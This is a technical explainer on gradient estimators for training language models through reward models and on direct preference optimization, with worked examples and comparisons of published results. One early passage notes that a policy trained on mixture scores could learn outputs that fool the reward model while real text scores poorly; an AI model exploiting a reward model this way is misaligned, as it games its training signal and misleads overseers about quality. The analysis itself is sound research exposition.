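In a longer response, the policy also needs an input for its next step. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) describes a system that feeds each mixture back into the policy as if it were an ordinary token embedding. The policy uses that input to produce the next mixture, and this repeats until the response ends and the reward model scores the whole sequence of mixtures. The derivative can then account for how an early word affects later ones. But the policy and the reward model must both process inputs that differ from the text they were built for.

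Mixtures can also carry information that real tokens can't. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments, one network described an image to another in symbols, and the second had to pick that image out of 128. When the networks were trained with mixtures and tested with real symbols, the success rate fell by up to 20%, because the exact proportions of a mixture had become part of the message. A policy trained on a reward model's scores for mixtures could similarly learn to produce mixtures that score well, even if the words users read don't score well.

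### Gumbel-softmax

An expected embedding is the same on every run, while a language model normally samples tokens at random. Gumbel-softmax restores the randomness and brings each mixture closer to a single token. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced it, and another group discovered the same distribution independently.

It builds on an older way to draw a token. A program generates a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token, converts it to Gumbel noise, $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, adds the noise to the token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness now comes from the noise, which doesn't depend on the policy. The only step that blocks the derivative is picking the largest total, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax:

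$$\tilde y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

The weights $\tilde y_i$ then replace $p_i$ in the mixture of embeddings. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mixture is to a real draw. Suppose we add noise of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3 to the three-token vocabulary's logits of 2, 1 and 0. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so a real draw would pick the second token. With $\tau$ at 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04. With $\tau$ at 0.1, they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost zero.

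Lowering the temperature makes the reward model's input more like real text but makes the gradient noisier. At low temperatures, most draws put nearly all the weight on one token, and the derivatives of the weights with respect to the logits are close to zero. Occasionally the top tokens nearly tie, and the derivatives are very large. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. In one experiment they stopped at 0.5, so the mixtures never became real tokens.

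Gumbel-softmax worked well on small image models. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, a network learned to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using 20 internal variables with ten options each. The test loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 with REINFORCE, where lower is better. Two differences make this weak evidence about reward models. First, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, not ten options. Second, the part of the network that received mixtures of options was training at the same time, so it could learn to handle them, whereas a standard reward model trains on finished text and then stays frozen while the policy changes.

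### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator gives the reward model a real token but computes the derivative as though it had received a mixture. In the notation that Hu and colleagues use for the reward model's input, it is

$$\tilde e = \bar e + \mathrm{sg}(e-\bar e)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the token the policy picked, and $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the bracketed term as a constant when it computes the derivative. The two copies of $\bar e$ cancel when the program computes the score, so the reward model receives $e$. The derivative passes only through the first $\bar e$, and from there to the policy's probabilities.

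Geoffrey Hinton presented the straight-through estimator in a 2012 online course. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and described it as heuristic. It can be combined with Gumbel-softmax, so that the program picks the token with the largest noisy total, then uses the derivative of the softmax weights. Nel recommends this combination for language models because it earned more reward than PPO in a trial.

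The estimator ensures that the reward model scores text a user could read. The derivative is still approximate, because it uses the slope at the chosen token to predict how the score would change if a different token were chosen. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but low in variance and reports that it works well in practice, though the paper's own unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks.

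Havrylov and Titov compared the combined version with REINFORCE in their image game, using messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge, and its messages were less successful. It did better only when messages were a single symbol long. The researchers speculated that avoiding bias mattered more than reducing variance when the task was that easy.

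They also used small changes to the weights to estimate whether the straight-through direction, despite its bias, would improve the true objective. After 400 updates, it did so more than 99% of the time. This is encouraging because a biased gradient can still train a network well if it keeps pointing roughly uphill. But the receiving network was again learning alongside the sender, whereas a frozen reward model doesn't learn alongside the policy.

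### Bias and variance in a one-word response

A small example shows how the bias can reverse the direction of training. Suppose each response is one word. The policy writes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, where $p$ is the sigmoid of an adjustable number $t$. The reward model's embedding is a single number, 1 for A and 0 for B, and its score is

$$R(e) = 5e - 4e^2$$

A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the average score is $p$ and the best policy always writes A. The true gradient of the average score with respect to $t$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 when $p$ is 0.7.

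REINFORCE multiplies the score by the derivative of the chosen word's log-probability. Its estimate is 0.30 if the policy writes A and 0 if it writes B, for a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. Bengio and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased for any unit that outputs 0 or 1. Averaging 100 samples would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.014. In this example, subtracting a baseline of 0.3 from the score would remove the noise, because the estimate would then be 0.21 for both words.

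The expected embedding is 0.7, where the reward model's slope is $5 - 8 \times 0.7 = -0.6$. Multiplying by 0.21, the derivative of the embedding with respect to $t$, gives a gradient of −0.126. The gradient has no noise, but its sign is wrong, so training makes A less likely. Training would keep lowering $p$ until it reached 0.625, where the mixture scores 1.56, more than either real word. The average score of the words the policy writes would fall from 0.70 to 0.625.

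The straight-through estimator uses the slope at the chosen word, which is −3 at A and 5 at B. The estimates are −0.63 and 1.05, and they also average −0.126. Each slope predicts that the other word scores higher. A straight line from A predicts a score of 4 for B, which actually scores 0, and one from B predicts 5 for A, which actually scores 1. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.77, so in this case the method is biased and noisier than REINFORCE.

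The example uses a curved reward model to show the failure. If the reward model were linear, with $R(e) = e$, the expected embedding and the straight-through estimator would both give exactly 0.21 every time. A single REINFORCE sample would still have a standard deviation of 0.14, so both methods would be better than it.

The linear and curved reward models have matching scores for every real response but gradients with opposite signs. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the true gradient depends only on scores for real tokens, while these methods also depend on how the scoring function behaves between them. Preference data contains only real text, so the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't directly constrain that behavior, and a reward model could predict human choices perfectly and still have misleading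 gradients.

### Reducing the bias

Gumbel-softmax reduces the bias in this example. At a temperature of 1, its average gradient is 0.05, which has the right sign but is only about a quarter of the true value, 0.21. Lower temperatures bring the average closer to the true value but increase the noise.

ReinMax, a 2023 refinement of the straight-through estimator that Gourevitch and colleagues describe, corrects for curvature. The true gradient depends on the difference between the scores of A and B, which is 1. ReinMax weights its estimates so that, on average, they use the mean of the slopes at the two words, (−3 + 5)/2, which is also 1. This makes ReinMax exact on average for any quadratic reward, but only approximate for more complicated ones. Its estimates here are −0.45 for A and 1.75 for B.

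The table gives the results for a single sample when $p$ is 0.7.

| Method | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.21 | none |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Expected embedding | −0.126 | 0 |
| Straight-through | −0.126 | 0.77 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.17 |
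| ReinMax | 0.21 | 1.01 |

REINFORCE is the better choice for this curve, but it wouldn't necessarily be better for long responses, where the variance of policy gradients grows. Nel sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients never have higher variance than REINFORCE gradients under "mild regularity conditions" on the reward. This example counts against that general claim. The curve is smooth, yet Gumbel-softmax has a higher standard deviation than REINFORCE at all three temperatures, and nearly twice as high even at a temperature of 1. The claim needs stronger conditions, such as a limit on how steep the reward model can be between tokens.

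Gourevitch and colleagues propose a newer alternative, ReDGE, which borrows from the diffusion models used to generate images. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in stages. At each stage, a component called a denoiser estimates what the clean result would be. Image generators have to train a neural network to do this. For a choice among tokens, a simple formula gives the exact answer, so ReDGE needs no extra training:

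$$\hat x_0 = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(z + \frac{\alpha_s\, x_s}{\sigma_s^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $x_s$ is the noisy vector at stage $s$, and $\alpha_s$ and $\sigma_s$ set its signal and noise levels. ReDGE starts with a random vector with one entry per token. It computes $\hat x_0$, moves the noisy vector partway toward $\hat x_0$, and repeats this at a lower noise level. The final vector is close to a single token but still changes smoothly with the logits, so the whole process can be differentiated.

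With a single stage, ReDGE is the same as the straight-through estimator. When the final noise level is very low, the result is almost a real token, but the derivative almost vanishes. The temperature in Gumbel-softmax involves the same compromise. Gourevitch and colleagues recommend three to five stages and a moderate final noise level.

No method did best in every ReDGE experiment. One experiment used gradients to guide a pretrained model that fills in Sudoku grids, with a reward based on how many rules a grid breaks. The unguided model solved about 1% of 1,000 puzzles. ReDGE raised this to 89%, the strongest existing methods reached the mid-80s, and the straight-through estimator did substantially worse. When the researchers removed the pretrained model and optimized the grids directly, the best methods solved more than 90% and ReDGE lagged behind. On a task that matched generated images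 to written descriptions, ReDGE and the straight-through estimator did about equally well.

None of these experiments trained a language model on human preferences. ReDGE's formulas also assume that the policy fills each position independently, as a Sudoku model can when it fills in many cells at once. An ordinary language model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so a developer would have to apply ReDGE one token at a time.

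### Shared vocabularies and memory

The policy and the reward model need compatible vocabularies, so entry 500, for example, must be the same token in both. A mixture gives a weight to each of the policy's tokens, and the reward model must have an embedding to multiply by each weight. The two networks don't need the same embeddings, because the program can combine the mixture's weights with the reward model's own embeddings.

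If two vocabularies contain the same tokens in a different order, a table can map one to the other. If they split words differently, a program can still convert finished text between them, but it can't convert a mixture that is 60% "un" and 40% "very". Developers can avoid the problem by choosing both networks from the same family, as Hu and colleagues did when they paired a Qwen3 policy with a reward model built on Qwen3, and a Llama 3.1 policy with one built on Llama 3.1. Requiring a shared family rules out many otherwise suitable reward models.

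Differentiating through the reward model can also take a lot of memory. In ordinary RLHF, the policy can generate a response without storing the intermediate results needed for backpropagation. The program then runs the finished text through the policy again, processing all the tokens in parallel, to compute the derivatives of their log-probabilities. If each mixture feeds into the next step, the derivative must instead pass back through every generation step, so the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results from every layer at every step, along with those of the reward model.

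The mixtures also take up memory. A 300-token response with a vocabulary of 32,000 requires 9.6 million weights. Nel's system keeps only the 256 most likely tokens at each step, which reduces this to 76,800. Tokens outside the top 256 receive no gradient at that step, so the reward gradient can't directly raise the probability of a very unlikely token. Nel also uses gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but adds computation by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass.

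A program can avoid most of this computation by treating the sampled text as fixed. A single backward pass through the reward model then gives the derivative at every position. These derivatives leave out how changing an early word would alter what the policy writes afterward. For example, they may show that "however" would fit poorly before the existing next sentence, even though the policy would have written a different sentence after it.

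### Using the derivative only to assign credit

Hu and colleagues use this less computationally demanding approach and keep the policy gradient. Their method, DATC, starts with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. It then uses the reward model's derivative to determine which tokens should receive more of the update.

For each position in a response, the program computes the straight-through gradient of the score with respect to the policy's logits and compares it with the direction that would make the sampled token more likely. If the two point the same way, the gradient predicts that making the token more likely would raise the score. The program multiplies each prediction by the response's advantage, then applies a softmax and scales the resulting weights to average one.

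Suppose a four-token response has an advantage of 1 and the predictions for its tokens are 1, 0, 0 and −1. With a softmax temperature of 1, the tokens' advantages become 2.14, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.29. If the response's advantage were −1, the tokens' advantages would be −0.29, −0.79, −0.79 and −2.14, so training would suppress the last token most. A cap limits each token's share.

This addresses the credit-assignment problem that policy gradients have with long responses. It also limits the damage from misleading slopes, because the weights are always positive and the derivative therefore can't turn an increase in a token's probability into a decrease. In the one-word example, the only token must have a weight of one, so DATC leaves the policy gradient unchanged. In a longer response, a misleading slope can still direct most of the update to the wrong tokens. The weighting also makes the update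 biased, because the weights depend on which tokens the policy sampled.

Hu and colleagues report that their method gets higher average scores than GRPO with both model families. It still uses reinforcement learning, which Gwern hoped to do away with. The policy still samples real text, the reward model scores each response, and GRPO compares those scores to determine whether a response should become more or less likely.

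## The case for training on preferences directly

Hu and colleagues' method still has the policy write new responses, and choosing each token blocks the derivative. A preference dataset already contains finished responses, and the policy's probability of writing any one of them is differentiable. Training can therefore make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a reward model, new samples or a policy gradient. The hard part is deciding how far to move each probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) derives the amount from the KL-penalized objective that RLHF maximizes. Another proposal is to have people mark the individual words they object to, which would provide more detailed feedback.

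### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started with the average score minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, this is a sum over every possible response:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Moving the score inside the logarithm gives the same quantity in another form:

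$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. These values don't sum to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

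The objective now equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The three-token vocabulary from earlier has reference probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and scores of 0.4, 1.2 and 0. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the values before division are 1.480, 2.701 and 0.090, and their total, $Z(x)$, is 4.271. Dividing by this total gives the best policy's probabilities of 0.347, 0.632 and 0.021. This calculation is easy for three one-token responses, but GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{1410}$ responses of 300 tokens, so no program can compute $Z(x)$ by summing over all of them.

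Rafailov and colleagues avoided this sum by solving the formula for the score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is −0.326, 0.474 and −0.726 for the three tokens. The second term is 0.726 for all of them, and adding it recovers the scores of 0.4, 1.2 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the second term cancels. For the first two tokens, the first terms differ by 0.474 − (−0.326) = 0.8, and the scores differ by the same amount, 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

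The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Soft tokens are an input to a separate reward model, but the log-probabilities in this loss are the reward itself, so training changes a response's score by changing the policy's weights. Two of the objections to giving a reward model log-probabilities therefore don't apply. First, the formula specifies which two models' probabilities to use, and a program can compute both from the text the labelers read. Second, the policy can't exploit a reward model's bias toward confident wording, because there is no separate reward model.

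Using the policy as its own reward model doesn't limit the preferences it can represent, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose log-ratio matches it up to a per-prompt constant, which the loss ignores.

DPO is also much simpler to run. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 account of the mathematics, it needs less memory than RLHF and doesn't generate text during training.

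### One pair in numbers

Suppose a person preferred response A to response B. The reference model gives A a log-probability of −42 and B a log-probability of −35. Partway through training, the policy gives them −40 and −36. With $\beta$ at 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.2 and B's is −0.1. The difference is 0.3, so the policy predicts a 57% chance that the person prefers A, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training the policy and the reference model were identical, so both rewards were zero and the loss was 0.69.

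The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. In the example, the number in front of the brackets has a magnitude of 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.043. An update raises the log-probability of A's tokens and lowers that of B's tokens in proportion to this number. Once the difference in rewards reaches 1.4, the number falls to 0.020, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

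Policy gradients and DPO both scale the derivatives of log-probabilities. A policy gradient scales them by a reward model's score for a new response, while DPO uses a multiplier computed from the policy's probabilities for two responses already in the dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as an advantage because DPO avoids the noise of estimating the reward from single samples. The paper also notes that lowering DPO's loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

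The example shows that the loss doesn't always reflect which response the policy is more likely to write. A has the higher implicit reward, but the policy is about 55 times more likely to write B. The reward depends on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on its current probability, which determines how often users see the response.

### Where DPO and RLHF part

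Suppose training increases the difference in rewards to 1.4. The policy could get there with log-probabilities of −38 for A and −45 for B, or with −47 and −54. The loss is 0.22 either way, but A is 55 times more likely than it was under the reference model in the first case and about 150 times less likely in the second. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which applies DPO to speech synthesis, points out that the loss doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely. If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the loss on this pair doesn't depend on whether those responses are any good.

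*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses in which RLHF puts all the probability on the first, while a family of policies minimizes the DPO loss. This can happen if people compared only the first two responses. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the second response's probability approaches zero, even if most of the remaining probability goes to the third. In RLHF, a policy that produced the third response would incur a large KL penalty if the reference model assigned it a probability near zero. DPO can't apply that penalty to a response missing from its data.

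The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows what can go wrong when it can't. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second, the best one, less likely. The dataset has 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other pairs.

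DPO raises $\theta$ to 0.40 because raising it is the only way to fit the 50 comparisons the first response tends to win. The best response ends up the least likely, with a probability of 0.21, and the average score is 0.895, lower than the average of 1 from choosing at random. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO moves $\theta$ to −0.43 and the average rises to 1.17. Reinforcement learning with accurate scores would lower $\theta$ in both cases, because lowering it raises the average score however often people compared each pair. A real language model is far more flexible than this policy, but it also uses the same weights for many responses, so adjusting them for one response can affect others.

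*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions, and that popular variants of DPO don't address this. IPO aims to handle noisy labels better, KTO accepts a separate good or bad rating for each response, and ORPO adds supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, all three keep a structure similar to DPO's.

DPO may also owe much of its success to imitating the preferred responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) altered UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to separate the quality of the preferred responses from the gap between preferred and rejected ones. With the gap held constant, better preferred responses raised a length-adjusted benchmark score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. The gap mattered much less. If this holds generally, developers would gain more from finding excellent responses than from finding pairs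 that differ clearly in quality.

### Marking the bad words

DPO still learns from one judgment about a whole response. In a 2020 commentary on the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why labelers should give such coarse feedback. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader can see that "Canada" is the problem, but RLHF records only that the reader disliked the whole text. A reward model then has to learn why the reader disliked it, and the policy has to learn which tokens led to the low score. Nostalgebraist thought these steps were unnecessary, because the reader's objection was already about the probability of one token.

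Annotators could instead select the bad tokens or steer the model as it wrote. Training would then make tokens marked good more likely and those marked bad less likely. This would need no reward model and would remove the credit-assignment problem, because the annotator would already have identified which tokens were good or bad.

One commenter asked whether the proposal would still need a model to turn people's marks into probabilities, in which case it would be OpenAI's design with credit assigned over one token instead of a whole response. nostalgebraist wanted a fixed rule instead of a learned model, but agreed that some versions would resemble reinforcement learning with a reward for each token and a KL penalty. Just shortening the period over which OpenAI's method assigns credit wouldn't work, because the reward arrives at the end and only the last token would get credit. Gwern preferred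 another way to avoid reinforcement learning, gradient ascent on the reward model.

nostalgebraist conceded that the proposal didn't settle on a single loss, and the choice matters. Suppose that after "Paris, the capital of" the policy gives "France" a probability of 0.60, "Canada" 0.30 and "Texas" 0.10. Lowering the logit of "Canada" by 2 changes these to 0.81, 0.05 and 0.14. The correct word gains most, but "Texas" also becomes more likely. The mark identifies an error without supplying the correction. The simplest rule also has no natural stopping point, because a log-probability can keep falling indefinitely. The degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw without DPO's weighting suggests that this is a practical problem, although they raised and lowered whole responses.

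Many faults can't be traced to a single token. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain only accurate words. Even in the example, if the article were about Ottawa, "Paris" would be the mistake and "Canada" would be correct. nostalgebraist accepted that OpenAI's approach makes most sense where people can't judge quality token by token. Marking individual tokens therefore seems best suited to local errors, such as a wrong name or number, and could supplement comparisons between whole responses.

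In mathematics, people have labeled the individual steps of a solution, which are easier to judge than single tokens. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute that uses the log-ratio from DPO. Because log-probabilities add up across tokens, a response's implicit reward divides into one part for each token:

$$\hat r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

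Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the response before it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the fall from 0.30 to 0.05 gives "Canada" a reward of −0.17, and the rise in "France" gives it 0.03. Related methods use these values as token-level rewards for reinforcement learning, and can learn them from labels that record only whether the whole response was correct. However, the training loss constrains only each response's total reward, so the lowest reward may not fall on the token a person would have marked.

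### Early comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true score. This let them compare how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with various methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the true score. PPO's lower reward in that case must come from how those runs optimized the policy, since they didn't depend on a learned reward model.

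They then trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts. At the best setting for each method, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

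"Direct Preference Optimization" tested a publicly available PPO model on dialogue, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned base model. The paper instead used the best of 128 sampled responses, as scored by a reward model, as a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did about as well as that proxy or better, but it wasn't tested on dialogue against a well-tuned PPO policy.

Later comparisons of PPO and DPO were mixed. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, the ranking of the two methods depended on the task. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, GPT-4 chose PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. A win for either method doesn't show why it won, because the two differ in their loss, their source of responses and their use of a reward model, and PPO is hard to tune.

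### Fresh responses with the same loss

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the value of using a reward model and sampling fresh responses from the policy. They start with the puzzle of why either would help. All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, so passing them through it can only lose information. Sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments either. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum, so under those conditions RLHF should gain nothing from its extra steps.

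In practice, online DPO did outperform offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the two using Pythia models, a family of open language models, trained on the Reddit summarization data. Every run used the DPO loss and the same settings, so only the training pairs differed. Offline DPO used the human comparisons. For online DPO, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked 25 new responses to each prompt, and the top and bottom ones formed a new pair. The table gives the paper's figures for the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the human-written references, averaged over three runs.

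| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO, responses from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, responses from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Extra training doesn't explain the difference. Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO scored about six points higher than one pass of offline DPO at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. For the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO beat a second offline pass by seven points.

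None of these runs used a policy gradient. The results support training a separate reward model and applying it to new responses, but they don't show that the policy needs PPO or REINFORCE afterward. A developer could keep DPO's simple loss and still get most of the benefit. Generating and scoring the responses would take time, though, and saving time was one of DPO's aims. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often work better, but argues that offline methods still deserve study. One compromise, weighted preference optimization, keeps the fixed dataset and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy could plausibly have written.

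### Possible reasons for the advantage

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the online advantage. One is that new responses help the optimizer find the solution, even if the existing data already determine it. To test this, they nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding prompts. The preference rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

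Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the human comparisons included responses from many policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned model's responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 65.2%, so online DPO still had an advantage when the data was less varied.

A third explanation is that DPO can't enforce the KL penalty on responses outside its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. However, their online and offline runs used the same form of regularization, and earlier studies found that adding a KL term to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

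They favor the explanation that recognizing a good summary may be easier than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model could learn a simple rule for judging summaries from the human comparisons. Reinforcement learning would then find a policy that does well by that rule. Together, these two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies.

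Experiments with reward models of different sizes gave some support for this, since judging summaries appeared to need a smaller network than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked the best, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model worked almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. When the policy was the smaller size, a much larger reward model didn't noticeably help.

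The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging became as hard as writing. They tested this with two-word summaries, which need little planning. Offline DPO scored 21.9% and further online training scored 23.2%. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A judge that can't see the reference would have to know its text to apply ROUGE-L, and a writer with that knowledge could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, further online training 0.352, and a second offline pass 0.358.

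Both predictions held, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that can't predict the hidden reference will rank new responses badly, and training on bad rankings shouldn't help, whatever explains the usual advantage. The evidence also comes mainly from one summarization dataset and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

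*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested language models as judges in mathematics. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge its own responses had limited success, and using it as the reward model improved the policy no more than using an untrained judge of the same size. A reward model the same size as the policy was enough in the summarization experiments but not here, which complicates the idea that judging is generally easier than generating. The researchers conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy.

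The source of the reward model's training data mattered as well. They trained three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model, each on responses from a different source. All three became more accurate on responses like those in their training data, but the two trained on other models' responses didn't improve the policy. So once the policy's responses no longer resemble an old dataset, a reward model trained on that dataset may lose much of the advantage that Swamy and colleagues measured.

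### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

Besides comparing the policies each method produces, researchers can test the implicit reward itself by checking how often it ranks the preferred response higher in comparisons it wasn't trained on. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that reward models with a scoring layer assigned higher likelihood to held-out human choices than DPO's implicit reward did, 0.593 against 0.526 for the smaller Pythia model. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward raised its figure to 0.567, so the reference model accounted for only part of the gap.

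Swamy and colleagues attribute the rest to the same gap between judging and writing. They reason that because an implicit reward consists of the policy's own probabilities, it must learn the harder skill of writing to be able to judge. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject that explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy might separate correct from incorrect answers without error and still write a correct one fewer than three times in a trillion.

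They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to distinguish correct routes from incorrect ones. On new examples, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the scoring layer 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

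This result counts against Swamy and colleagues' explanation of ranking accuracy. It also shows how DPO can fail to train a capable policy, since a policy with a nearly perfect implicit reward couldn't do the task. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between judging and writing may still explain why RLHF often produces better policies.

Razin and colleagues attribute this to implicit rewards depending too heavily on particular words. Suppose we train a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" and update only its last layer, the unembedding layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token. In the DPO loss, the softmax's denominator cancels between the two answers, so training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The difference between the rewards for "Sure" and "Nope" therefore stays at zero. They prove that for one-token responses, an implicit reward trained this way does no better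 than chance on tokens it hasn't seen in training.

With a scoring layer, an update changes the score of a new response in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_w-h_l)$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states. If the state after "Sure" resembles the state after "Yes", teaching the model to prefer "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure".

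With longer responses, an implicit reward can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four versions of each reply. Both models ranked the original replies perfectly. When they were tested on paraphrases, the model with a scoring layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Training on one wording had lowered the rewards of other wordings with the same meaning.

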